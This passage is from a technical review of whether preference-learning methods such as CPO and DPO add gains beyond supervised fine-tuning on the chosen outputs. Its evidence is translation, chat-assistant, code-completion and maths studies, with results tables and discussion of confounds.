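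Xu and colleagues have better evidence from human judges, who rated translations of 400 Chinese sentences into English on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating rose from 4.86 for the starting model to 5.16 for CPO. This supports a real improvement, but the judges did not rate a model trained with SFT on the chosen translations. On automatic metrics for Chinese-to-English translation, that SFT model achieved 44% of CPO's gain on xCOMET-QE and 59% on CometKiwi, so it might also have achieved a good part of the gain in human ratings.

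One of their ablations kept the chosen translations but replaced each rejected one with a damaged copy of the chosen one, made by deleting words and swapping adjacent ones. For translation out of English, CPO's lead over SFT shrank from 1.51 to 0.26 points on xCOMET-QE and from 3.32 to 0.71 on CometKiwi. Most of that lead therefore depended on which texts CPO rejected. That may be because real near-misses are more informative, but damaged copies also have low probabilities from the start, which makes $w$ small and weakens the pairwise term.

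### The same training under other metrics

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues focused on the best-only comparison in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Ninth Conference on Machine Translation, November 2024). They used the same starting model, source sentences and three candidate writers as Xu and colleagues, and the same training settings for SFT and CPO. Unlike Xu and colleagues, they picked the preferred and rejected translations with one metric at a time, so they could check how far a gain on that metric carried over to others.

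One of the other metrics was chrF, which counts character sequences shared with a reference. The table shows results on WMT22 when xCOMET-QE selected the pairs.

| Metric and direction | Starting model | SFT on chosen | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| xCOMET-QE, into English | 87.80 | 89.13 | 89.95 |
| xCOMET-QE, out of English | 91.91 | 92.38 | 92.75 |
| CometKiwi, into English | 80.86 | 81.49 | 81.89 |
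| CometKiwi, out of English | 81.17 | 81.67 | 83.60 |
| chrF, into English | 58.53 | 59.82 | 59.83 |
| chrF, out of English | 49.49 | 50.28 | 47.69 |

On the metric used to select the pairs, CPO scores 0.82 points higher than SFT for translation into English and 0.37 points higher for translation out of English. SFT produces 62% and 56% of CPO's total gains, respectively. Out of English, SFT now improves on the starting model, whereas in the original study it scored slightly below that model. The baseline's strength evidently depends on details such as the selection metric, even with the same model and source sentences.

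On chrF, the residual gain is almost zero into English and −2.59 out of English. SFT improves all six scores in the table, while CPO produces larger gains on the neural metrics but a loss in text matching. The same pattern appears on the 2023 test set, where SFT raises chrF out of English from 47.31 to 48.38 and CPO lowers it to 44.29.

A good translation can have a lower chrF if it paraphrases the reference and so shares little text with it. MetricX, a neural metric from outside the COMET family, also compares translations with the reference, but CPO does best on it. For translation out of English, the MetricX error score is 1.83 for the starting model, 1.77 for SFT and 1.64 for CPO. This is some evidence against the idea that CPO only exploits xCOMET-QE, although neural metrics learn from similar human ratings and may miss the same errors.

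Neural metrics can disagree with each other too. When CometKiwi was used to select the pairs, CPO beat SFT in translation out of English by 1.71 points on CometKiwi but trailed it by 0.25 on xCOMET-QE. Whether any gain remains over SFT therefore depends on which metric a study reports. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had no human evaluation to settle such conflicts.

### Who wrote the chosen translations

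Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also varied the source of the chosen translations. In each of three arms, all the chosen translations came from one source, and they dropped any sentence for which neither of the other two candidates scored lower, so the chosen translation in every pair still had the higher xCOMET-QE score. The table also includes an arm without human references and one in which ALMA-13B wrote all the candidates.

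| Chosen translations | SFT, xCOMET-QE into English | CPO, xCOMET-QE into English | SFT, xCOMET-QE out of English | CPO, xCOMET-QE out of English | SFT, chrF out of English | CPO, chrF out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all three writers | 89.13 | 89.95 | 92.38 | 92.75 | 50.28 | 47.69 |
| Always the human reference | 88.04 | 81.95 | 92.35 | 86.97 | 50.12 | 39.81 |
| Always GPT-4 | 89.81 | 89.69 | 91.96 | 90.50 | 50.73 | 50.22 |
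| Always ALMA-13B | 88.17 | 87.94 | 91.94 | 91.75 | 49.35 | 48.56 |
| Best of GPT-4 and ALMA-13B | 89.32 | 89.91 | 92.22 | 92.44 | 50.05 | 50.67 |
| ALMA-13B's better samples | 88.51 | 89.35 | 92.17 | 92.69 | 49.41 | 49.02 |

When the human reference is always the preferred output, CPO's score on translation into English falls to 81.95, almost 6 points below the starting model's 87.80, while SFT on the same references reaches 88.04. CPO's chrF scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, also fall sharply, so it did not simply learn to write like the references.

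The loss may explain the result, though the study did not test this explanation. References are often unlike the model's own writing, so many pairs start with a large $w$, and training on them strongly lowers the probability of translations that the model would normally produce. If the same writer is always chosen, the model can also lower the pairwise loss by learning to distinguish that writer's style from the others, even if the style doesn't make translations better. CPO also loses to SFT when GPT-4 or ALMA-13B is always chosen, but by much less.

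Into English, SFT on GPT-4's translations is also a stronger baseline than SFT on the best of the three candidates. It scores 89.81, which reduces CPO's residual gain from 0.82 points to 0.14. On the 2023 test set, CPO leads this baseline by 0.20 on xCOMET-QE and trails it slightly on CometKiwi. So the candidates that a metric rates highest do not always make the best SFT data, and a researcher with access to a strong writer should also try SFT on that writer's outputs alone. Out of English, the GPT-4 arm is weaker than the best-only arm, so CPO's lead there remains.

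Removing human references from the pool reverses most of the drop in chrF. CPO then scores 50.67 chrF when translating out of English, higher than both SFT and the starting model. But its CometKiwi score falls from 83.60 to 81.97, and its lead over SFT on that metric shrinks from 1.93 to 0.64 points. The references seem to cause both the drop in chrF and much of the gain in CometKiwi.

The training pairs suggest a reason. In the full pool, the rejected translations had an average chrF of 78.5 and the chosen ones 76.0. A reference scores 100 against itself, so references were probably rejected somewhat more often than they were chosen. The pairwise term would then push the model away from reference-like wording, whereas SFT uses only the references that were chosen.

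### Candidates from the model itself

For the last row of the table, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations of each sentence from ALMA-13B. They picked pairs whose average scores were close to those in the three-writer dataset, about 97.3 for the chosen translations and 87.8 for the rejected ones. Matching these averages makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the writers.

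CPO still leads SFT by 0.84 points into English and 0.52 out of English. Its chrF out of English falls by 0.47 from the starting score, compared with 1.80 in the three-writer arm. Two samples from the same model tend to have similar wording, so a pairwise term that favors one over the other puts little pressure on the model to change its style.

When the model writes all the candidates, SFT also produces a smaller share of CPO's improvement on xCOMET-QE. The share is 46% into English and 33% out of English, compared with 62% and 56% when three writers supplied the candidates. The 2023 test set shows the same ordering. We would expect this if part of the best-only gain comes from imitating text that the model could not easily have written itself. The model's own candidates would then offer less new text to learn from, and the comparisons would account for more of the improvement.

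Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues then tried nine combinations of quality for the chosen and rejected samples. CPO did best when the chosen samples were as good as possible and the rejected ones scored, on average, about 90% as high as the model's usual output. This raised CPO's score to 89.58 for translation into English and 92.87 for translation out of English. They did not run a similar search for SFT, so these tuned scores are not a fair measure of CPO's remaining gain over SFT.

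### A pool without human references

In *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024) tested a broader pool. Their dataset, MT-Pref, has 18,000 source sentences in 18 translation directions, with candidates from up to six systems and no human references. Before building it, they asked professional linguists to rate 2,000 translations and compared the ratings with several metrics. Given five candidates, even the metric they selected picked one of the linguists' top-rated translations less than half the time. The chosen outputs in such datasets therefore only roughly match the ones people would prefer.

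They trained TowerInstruct-7B, a model specialised in translation, and tested it on WMT 2023.

| Training | COMET, into English | chrF, into English | COMET, out of English | chrF, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.77 | 58.87 | 84.32 | 52.25 |
| SFT on chosen | 82.79 | 59.30 | 84.26 | 53.29 |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.18 | 59.86 | 84.85 | 53.27 |
| CPO | 83.14 | 59.62 | 85.05 | 52.95 |

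SFT on the chosen translations leaves COMET almost unchanged, so nearly all of CPO's COMET gain is residual gain. CPO also raises chrF above the starting score in both directions, although SFT scores slightly higher on chrF when translating out of English. Running DPO on the best-only model produced by SFT improves COMET further with no real loss in chrF, but the resulting model has also had more training. SFT and CPO results for a 13-billion-parameter version of the model are similar to those above.

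SFT taught the model more about translation quality than its COMET score suggests. Agrawal and colleagues measured how often a model gave the linguists' best translation a higher probability than their worst. The rate was 53.25% for the starting model, 58.50% after SFT and 59.50% after CPO. SFT therefore achieved most of CPO's improvement in ranking translations, though not its improvement in writing them.

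The same study trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on Xu and colleagues' older dataset. With 6,000 pairs from each dataset, COMET scores for translation out of English were nearly equal, but chrF was 51.02 with the older pairs and 52.98 with MT-Pref. Agrawal and colleagues point to length as an explanation, because the chosen translations in the older dataset are longer on average than the rejected ones, and the trained model's translations became much longer too. This is compatible with Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' finding about references, since the writers in a pool produce translations that differ in length as well as wording.

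### Literary translation in 2026

These comparisons all date from 2023 and 2024 and use pairs collected once, before training. *Better Literary Translation* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study of English-to-Chinese literary translation, got a less favourable result with such pairs. It used a large language model to translate 19,264 passages and revise each translation over several rounds, with separate prompts for fluency and literary effect. It then used the highest-scoring version of each passage as SFT data and formed preference pairs from versions with different scores.

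They first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the best versions. Each preference method then started from this best-only model. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the results on a 100-point scale.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| SFT on the dataset's original translations | 57.09 |
| SFT on the best versions | 65.74 |
| Then SimPO, another pairwise method | 62.62 |
| Then DPO | 63.39 |
| Then CPO | 63.67 |
| Then a reward model with reinforcement learning | 67.25 |

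Training on the best versions instead of the original translations raises the score by 8.65 points, with a loss that doesn't compare outputs. The best preference method adds another 1.51 points, while all three pairwise methods lower the score by 2 to 3 points. If the reference-only baseline had been the only one, the full gain of more than 10 points would have been attributed to preference learning.

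The training setup may have put the pairwise methods at a disadvantage. They used the same learning rate as SFT, a hundred times that of the reinforcement-learning stage. They also made roughly 4,200 updates, from three passes over about 180,000 pairs with a batch size of 128, compared with 450 for SFT. The translations in many pairs had similar scores. In the held-out set, 55% of pairs differed by less than 0.25 on a 5-point scale. Yang and colleagues had found earlier that pairing translations of neighbouring rank worked worse than pairing the best with the worst.

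The gain from reinforcement learning also does not come from preferences alone. The reward combined a model trained on the pairs with a small BLEU term and a penalty for badly formatted output. Removing the BLEU term gave a score of 64.48, and replacing the learned reward with BLEU gave 65.49, both below SFT. The published score of 67.25 is the best result from four BLEU weights. On the same judge's second scale, which does not use a reference, the lead over SFT was only 0.37 points.

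Reinforcement learning also sampled 16 new translations of each passage from the model in every pass, so it trained on text that was not in the best-only arm's training data. A closer control would run SFT on the best of those new samples.

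## Does the gain in general assistants survive training on the chosen outputs?

Two 2025 studies of general assistants reached conflicting results. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that SFT on the chosen outputs made a model worse, while DPO on the same pairs improved it. Pan and colleagues, whose theorems came up earlier, found that SFT on the chosen outputs produced nearly all of DPO's gain on a common chat benchmark. The main experiments in both studies start from the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, so the disagreement must come from the data, the settings or the tests.

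### Chosen outputs from weaker models

Geng and colleagues first took UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers by many language models, and removed every answer from a model rated above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The highest-rated model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rated 1176, on pairs of the remaining answers. The chosen outputs were better than the rejected ones but generally worse than what Llama could already write.

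| Training | Average of eight benchmarks | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | MMLU | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.9 | 24.9 | 78.2 | 71.8 | 81.6 |
| SFT on chosen | 56.1 | 8.9 | 59.9 | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 26.3 | 81.1 | 72.0 | 80.4 |

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests with those of a fixed opponent. IFEval checks explicit instructions such as a word limit, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and HumanEval+ tests coding. SFT lowered scores by 7.8 points on average, with more than half of the drop coming from AlpacaEval 2 and IFEval, while DPO raised them by 0.6. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct followed the same pattern, falling from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rising to 59.0 with DPO.

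DPO scores 8.4 points above the best-only baseline here, but SFT made the model worse, and no developer would choose the result over the unchanged starting model. The starting model is therefore the strongest baseline, and the residual gain over it is only 0.6 points. The damage from SFT also depends on the settings. Geng and colleagues searched fairly, trying six combinations of learning rate and number of passes for SFT and eight settings for DPO, but a much lower learning rate would have left the SFT model close to the starting score of 63.9.

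### Three bold headings against two

To control quality exactly, Geng and colleagues next defined it as the number of bold section headings in an answer. They added a request for bold sections to ordinary prompts and had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write answers with a fixed number of headings. A program checked the number. They then trained the same model on 16,384 examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

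| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on nine-heading answers | 24.6 |
| SFT on three-heading answers | 4.4 |
| SFT on two-heading answers | 2.9 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT on three-heading answers lowers the model's heading count towards three. DPO that prefers three headings to two raises the count to 81.1, although no training text has more than three. Reversing the preference on the same texts lowers the count to 1.1, so the result depends on the direction of the preference. DPO barely changes the model when both answers in a pair have the same number of headings, which rules out DPO adding headings regardless of what the pairs contain.

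DPO's optimum depends on the ratio between an output's frequencies among chosen and rejected outputs, which may explain why the heading count can go so far beyond the data. A neural network can extend that ratio to heading counts absent from the training data, and the pairs set no upper limit. In one published example, an answer with five headings became one with 89, with nearly every word in bold. By the experiment's definition this is a large improvement, but no reader would want it. SFT can also overshoot, as it did when training on nine-heading answers led to 24.6 headings.

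### The model's own answers as chosen outputs

A third experiment measured general quality again. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and its answers became the chosen outputs for its own training. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote the rejected outputs. Both used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. No judge compared the answers, so some of the rejected answers were probably better than the chosen ones they were paired with.

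DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, with gains on seven of the eight benchmarks, while SFT on the same chosen outputs lowered it to 62.7. DPO with reversed labels lowered it to 63.2, which is 1.1 points below DPO with the original labels. Of that difference, 0.4 points is improvement over the starting model, a small gain, and half of it comes from IFEval.

Oddly, imitating the model's own answers did more harm than training it to prefer a weaker model's answers. The chosen outputs match the model's own level by construction, so poor text cannot explain the harm. Geng and colleagues suggest overfitting. Greedy answers may contribute to this, since SFT on them concentrates probability on a single wording per prompt. Some of DPO's lead over a best-only baseline can therefore come from side effects of SFT largely unrelated to the quality of the chosen outputs.

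### Two weak teachers and a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved that a student can learn from the difference between two weaker teachers, in a setting much simpler than language modelling. The student sorts points $x$ from a $d$-dimensional normal distribution into two classes. The correct class depends on which side of a plane the point lies, and the plane is perpendicular to a vector $\theta^*$. The student and teachers are also vectors, and each has accuracy $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$, where $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that vector and $\theta^*$.

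For each point, the better teacher $\theta_c$ supplies the chosen label and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ the rejected one. The loss raises the log-probability of the chosen label and lowers that of the rejected label with equal weight. On average, a training step then moves the student in the direction

$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of this direction along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate than the rejected one, even if the student is better than both. The other components come from the teachers' errors. In high dimensions, these are usually almost orthogonal to the student's errors, so they do little harm at first.

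In an example from the paper, the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student. But if all the errors are exactly orthogonal, a direct calculation gives a peak accuracy of only 80.2%. With much longer training, accuracy falls towards 57%, below either teacher. SFT on the better teacher's labels would converge to that teacher's accuracy of 70%. The proof therefore supports the direction of the effect in the language-model experiments but gives no reason to expect a large one. Training also has to stop early for the student to benefit.

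### Chosen outputs from a strong pool

Pan and colleagues trained on much stronger text. They collected five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, including answers from strong models, and used a reward model to rank them as best, high, medium, low and worst. They did the same for 4,603 prompts from a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2. In their online DPO arm, they kept the best answers as fixed chosen outputs and freshly sampled the rejected ones, to test their theorem that the result should be close to SFT. The table shows UltraFeedback results averaged over three runs.

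| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| SFT on best | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |
| Online DPO | 37.6 | 62.0 | 74.5 | 58.0 | 79.7 |
| DPO, best over worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
| DPO, best over high | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| DPO, low over worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |

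When AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for answer length, SFT produces 93% of online DPO's gain. With Open Assistant 2, SFT scores 18.7 and online DPO scores 19.0. The theorem's prediction holds well, although online DPO is slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across the two datasets.

SFT scores lower than ordinary DPO with the best answer chosen and the worst rejected. DPO leads by only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, which on its own would suggest that the comparisons add almost nothing. The lead is also small on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 0.9 points. But it is 3.2 points on MMLU, 3.3 on IFEval and 5.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. SFT slightly lowers the MMLU and IFEval scores.

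Even on AlpacaEval 2, DPO beats SFT only with the right rejected outputs. It trails SFT when the rejected answer is the second-best one or comes from the medium or low group. These differences are small enough for tuning to matter, and Pan and colleagues report only one setting for each method, with SFT's learning rate twice DPO's.

The quality of the chosen output affects AlpacaEval 2 scores more than its gap from the rejected output does. With the worst output always rejected, replacing a low-quality chosen output with the best one raises the score from 25.8 to 36.5. This also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues built further datasets to separate the two effects. Raising the quality of the chosen outputs at a similar gap added 7.1 and 8.7 points in two comparisons. Widening the gap with worse rejected outputs and the same chosen outputs added only 0.8 and 1.4 points.

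The other benchmarks show less of this asymmetry. On MMLU, going from low to best chosen answers adds 3.4 points, and going from high to worst rejected answers adds 2.3. On IFEval, changing the rejected answers adds slightly more than changing the chosen ones, 1.4 points against 0.9.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small writers

A larger experiment by Geng and colleagues is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' view that the chosen outputs limit the final model. It builds on Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe's preference data cover 271,000 prompts with answers from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt became the chosen output.

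Geng and colleagues kept the same prompts and starting model, but took all the chosen outputs from one small model and all the rejected outputs from the next smaller model in the same family. The table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Average of the chosen outputs' writer | Average after DPO | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 57.2 | 12.2 |
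| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 36.1 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | Many strong models | 63.0 | 32.8 |

GPT-4o rated the chosen outputs of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model 3.98 out of 5 on average and those in the original data 4.44, but the two datasets produced equally good models. The 0.4-point lead means little because the score of 63.4 comes from the best of five random seeds, and the developers of Tülu 3 also picked their best seed. On AlpacaEval 2, the small Qwen model scores 17.8, half the score of the model trained on its answers.

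The models that wrote the chosen outputs are stronger on some tasks than their averages suggest. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scores 63.1 and the starting model 31.2, so the rise to 42.6 after DPO could come from imitating better answers. IFEval gives clearer evidence of improvement beyond the quality of the chosen outputs, because DPO raised the starting model's score from 71.3 to 78.6 even though the Qwen model scores only 64.0. With the Llama pairs, the GSM8K score rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the model that wrote the chosen outputs scored 75.7.

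Labelling by model size worked about as well as labelling with a strong judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9. But the larger Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scores 49.0 on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), against 77.7 for the 1.5-billion one. Training on the Qwen pairs lowered the Tülu model's score on this test from 87.7 to 62.3. Choosing the less resistant model's responses may explain part of the drop, but not all of it, since the Llama pairs lowered the score to 73.0 even though their chosen responses came from the more resistant model.

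### Are the chosen outputs better than the model's own?

The two studies may differ because of whether the chosen outputs are better than what the model already writes. If they are, SFT on them can improve the model, but if they are worse, imitating them makes the model worse, and any improvement has to come from the comparison between chosen and rejected outputs.

Geng and colleagues tested this directly. They had Qwen 2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer the same 100,000 prompts. They trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with SFT on individual models' answers and with DPO on all 21 pairings of a larger model with a smaller one. SFT raised the average across eleven benchmarks only when the answers came from a model stronger than the starting model, and answers from stronger models produced larger gains. This fits both the success of SFT in Pan and colleagues' experiments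 and its failure on the weak UltraFeedback pairs.

The quality of the chosen outputs does not explain DPO's results. When a suitable model wrote the rejected outputs, DPO improved the starting model at every size of the model that wrote the chosen outputs, and the gain almost stopped growing once that model matched the starting model. DPO with chosen outputs from the 3-billion-parameter model beat SFT on outputs from the 72-billion-parameter model. If the quality of the chosen outputs decided the result for both methods, SFT should have won easily.

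Geng and colleagues caution that further imitation may have had little to add, because Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already been through SFT on strong material, including answers by people and by GPT-4o. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that this is only partly right. SFT on strong answers almost tripled the same model's AlpacaEval 2 score, so the model still had a lot to learn about open-ended answers. But it added nothing on MMLU or IFEval. AlpacaEval 2 is only one of the eleven benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average, so the choice of benchmarks accounts for some of the disagreement.

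The search also favoured DPO. Geng and colleagues report the best pairing for each model that wrote chosen responses, and the 3-billion-parameter model had two possible pairings. With six settings per pairing, DPO had twelve tries, while SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's outputs had six.

Geng and colleagues also use a different DPO loss from Pan and colleagues, dividing each log-ratio by the length of the answer and setting $\beta$ to 5 or 10. For answers of about 700 tokens, the average for the 3-billion model, this corresponds to an ordinary $\beta$ of roughly 0.007 to 0.014, compared with 0.1 in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The smaller $\beta$ gives DPO more room to exceed the chosen outputs. It is less clear how far the models moved from their starting point, because Geng and colleagues also used much lower learning rates and one pass over the data instead of two.

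The same grid includes cases where best-only training wins. SFT on the 72-billion-parameter model's answers improved the starting model, but DPO that preferred those answers to ones from the 32-billion or 14-billion model made it worse. The probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected outputs fell during DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect the drop was especially harmful because even the rejected answers were much better than the starting model's own, so DPO taught the model to avoid good text. A milder form of the same problem may explain why DPO trailed SFT on AlpacaEval 2 when Pan and colleagues used second-best answers as the rejected outputs. Whether the comparisons add anything thus depends on how good both the chosen and the rejected outputs are relative to the model's own.

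### Expert answers and code in 2026

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the chosen outputs were better than the model's own by design. Seven specialists in fields such as Islamic ethics, theology and law looked for prompts that existing models handled badly, then wrote, edited or approved better answers. SFT on about 2,800 of these answers produced the large win described earlier.

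The preference pairs came from 2,243 of the 2,546 prompts in the SFT data, and an expert-authored answer was the chosen output in 91% of them. The model had therefore already trained on most of the chosen text, and the rejected outputs were the main addition. Experts preferred the model further trained on the pairs in 28.0% of judgements and the SFT model in 20.9%. The difference was not statistically significant when the judgements were aggregated by prompt ($p = 0.166$).

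Both models also went through a general DPO stage with about 190,000 other pairs, so this comparison measures what 5,386 specialised pairs add to that stage, not what DPO adds over no preference learning. The experts' agreement on individual prompts was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.036 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so 150 prompts could easily miss a modest improvement. Answer length is not a problem here, because the two models averaged 340 and 335 words, but it may have contributed to SFT's earlier win over a model that averaged 152.

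*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer best-only comparison, though for code completion, where the model fills a gap in a source file. The chosen output is the developer's real code, and the rejected one is a plausible but wrong completion by a much stronger model. SFT used only the chosen outputs from about 100,000 pairs, while DPO and ORPO used both outputs. ORPO is another preference method, which adds a term to SFT that compares the odds of the two outputs. The table shows how often the completion exactly matched the developer's code.

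| Training | 3-billion model | 7-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.9% | 42.9% |
| SFT on chosen | 58.7% | 61.7% |
| ORPO | 59.7% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 13.3% | 24.2% |

ORPO's residual gain is 1.0 and 0.7 points, even though the rejected outputs were designed to resemble likely mistakes. When the chosen output is correct code that the model often fails to write, imitating it provides almost all of the benefit. We would expect this if SFT works well whenever the chosen outputs are better than the model's own.

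DPO did far worse than no training at all. Erfanian and colleagues attribute this to the models writing past the end of the gap. But cutting the completions to the correct number of lines raises the 7-billion-parameter model's score only to 25.8%, so most of the errors must lie within those lines. Unlike ORPO, DPO has no SFT term to keep the chosen code probable. A general assistant may need this term less. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, the best SFT weight was 0.03, far below the 0.5 that made the SFT and DPO terms about equal at the start of training.

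### Splitting an annotation budget

A developer who has not yet collected data has to decide how much should be answers for SFT and how much should be comparisons. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) studied this choice with more than 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school maths. The runs started from pretrained models without any SFT, mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and divided budgets of up to 20,000 examples between SFT and DPO.

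With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, using a larger share of them as preference data usually helped. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT worked about as well as training on 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT. In maths, though, even the best split improved only modestly on SFT alone.

The SFT arm never trained on the chosen outputs from the preference data, so these results don't include a best-only baseline, and the advantage of a mixed budget could come partly from better answers in that data. Counting the budget in examples also gives preference learning more text. With 10,000 examples and a quarter for SFT, the model trains on 2,500 single answers and 7,500 pairs, or 17,500 outputs, compared with 10,000 for SFT alone.

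Raghavendra and colleagues also used different prompts for the two stages, because reusing prompts had given worse results in early experiments. If this holds generally, it could have made the added pairs less useful in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, which reused its SFT prompts.

Dropping SFT entirely worked badly, especially in maths. The pretrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, and even 10,000 preference pairs did not reliably teach it the required step-by-step format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before preference training improved performance on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The Llama models in Geng and colleagues' experiments were in the opposite situation, since they could already write better answers than the ones they imitated.

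The best split between SFT and preference data also depends on their prices. When GPT-4o produced the maths data, an SFT answer cost $0.0023 and a preference annotation $0.0011. For human annotators, Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that an answer costs one to two times as much as a comparison. At most of the price ratios they simulated, a small amount of SFT followed by mostly preference data was the better use of the budget. Giving SFT the larger share was better only when the budget was small or an answer cost much less than a comparison.

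## How is extra data controlled when the model generates its own training samples?

When a model generates its own training samples, the amount of data depends partly on the training method, so no experiment can hold every data count equal across methods. In some experiments, SFT on the model's own correct answers nearly matches a method that also learns from wrong ones, while in others it scores more than ten points lower.

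### Why the counts drift apart

Suppose a model answers a maths problem eight times and is right 30% of the time. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps the correct answers, 2.4 on average, and runs SFT on them. A method that also learns from mistakes trains on all eight. Both methods draw the same number of samples from the same prompts, but they train on different numbers of samples, so they usually also differ in tokens and updates. To keep eight correct answers, rejection sampling would have to draw about 27 samples, which takes more compute and also gives it a better chance of finding a rare solution.

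The numbers of correct and wrong answers also change during training. If the model's accuracy rises to 80%, eight samples contain on average 6.4 correct answers and 1.6 wrong ones. By then the arms are different models, so they write different text. A researcher can therefore fix only the prompts and the number of samples, whereas a fixed dataset would allow both arms to be given exactly the same outputs.

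### Two experiments from 2024

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own answers. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and a smaller set of grading examples. This model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair. After DPO on 3,964 pairs, the model won 49.2% of comparisons with a plain SFT baseline and lost 14.5%, as judged by GPT-4.

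Another arm instead added 11,254 answers with a perfect score of 5 to the original SFT data. It won 29% of comparisons with the same baseline and lost 30%, and the team found no setting that helped. This arm had more new answers than the DPO arm, whose 3,964 pairs contain 7,928 answers, so the number of answers cannot explain DPO's win.

However, the model may not have selected those answers well. On a test set with human rankings, it gave its perfect scores to the top-ranked answer 41.5% of the time, compared with about 35% for a random pick. It was much better at comparing two answers, ordering 78.7% of pairs correctly. DPO also made the model's answers about 40% longer on average, and Yuan, Pang and colleagues note that length may have affected the judgements.

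In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced the model's grades with a check of the final answer. Llama-2-70B-Chat generated 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school maths problems from GSM8K. Each preference pair combined a chosen solution that reached the right answer with a rejected one that reached a wrong answer. The loss combined DPO with an SFT term on the chosen solution, and the latest model generated new solutions at the start of each round. They repeated the experiment on multiple-choice science questions from ARC-Challenge and on the harder MATH problems.

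| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on human-written solutions | 63.5 | | |
| SFT on chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO alone | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| DPO with SFT term, one round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with SFT term, two rounds | 78.0 | 86.2 | 19.9 |
| DPO with SFT term, three rounds | 81.1 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

After one round, the combined loss beats SFT on the chosen solutions by 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC-Challenge and 0.9 on MATH, possibly because SFT on correct solutions raised the probability of the wrong ones almost as much, since the two share most of their wording.

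Pang and colleagues also tested whether later rounds helped only because they added data. Doubling the data in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy by 1.7 points for both methods, to 66.9% for SFT and 74.8% for the combined loss. A second round with new samples reached 78.0%. New solutions from an improved model therefore seem to help more than additional pairs from the old one.

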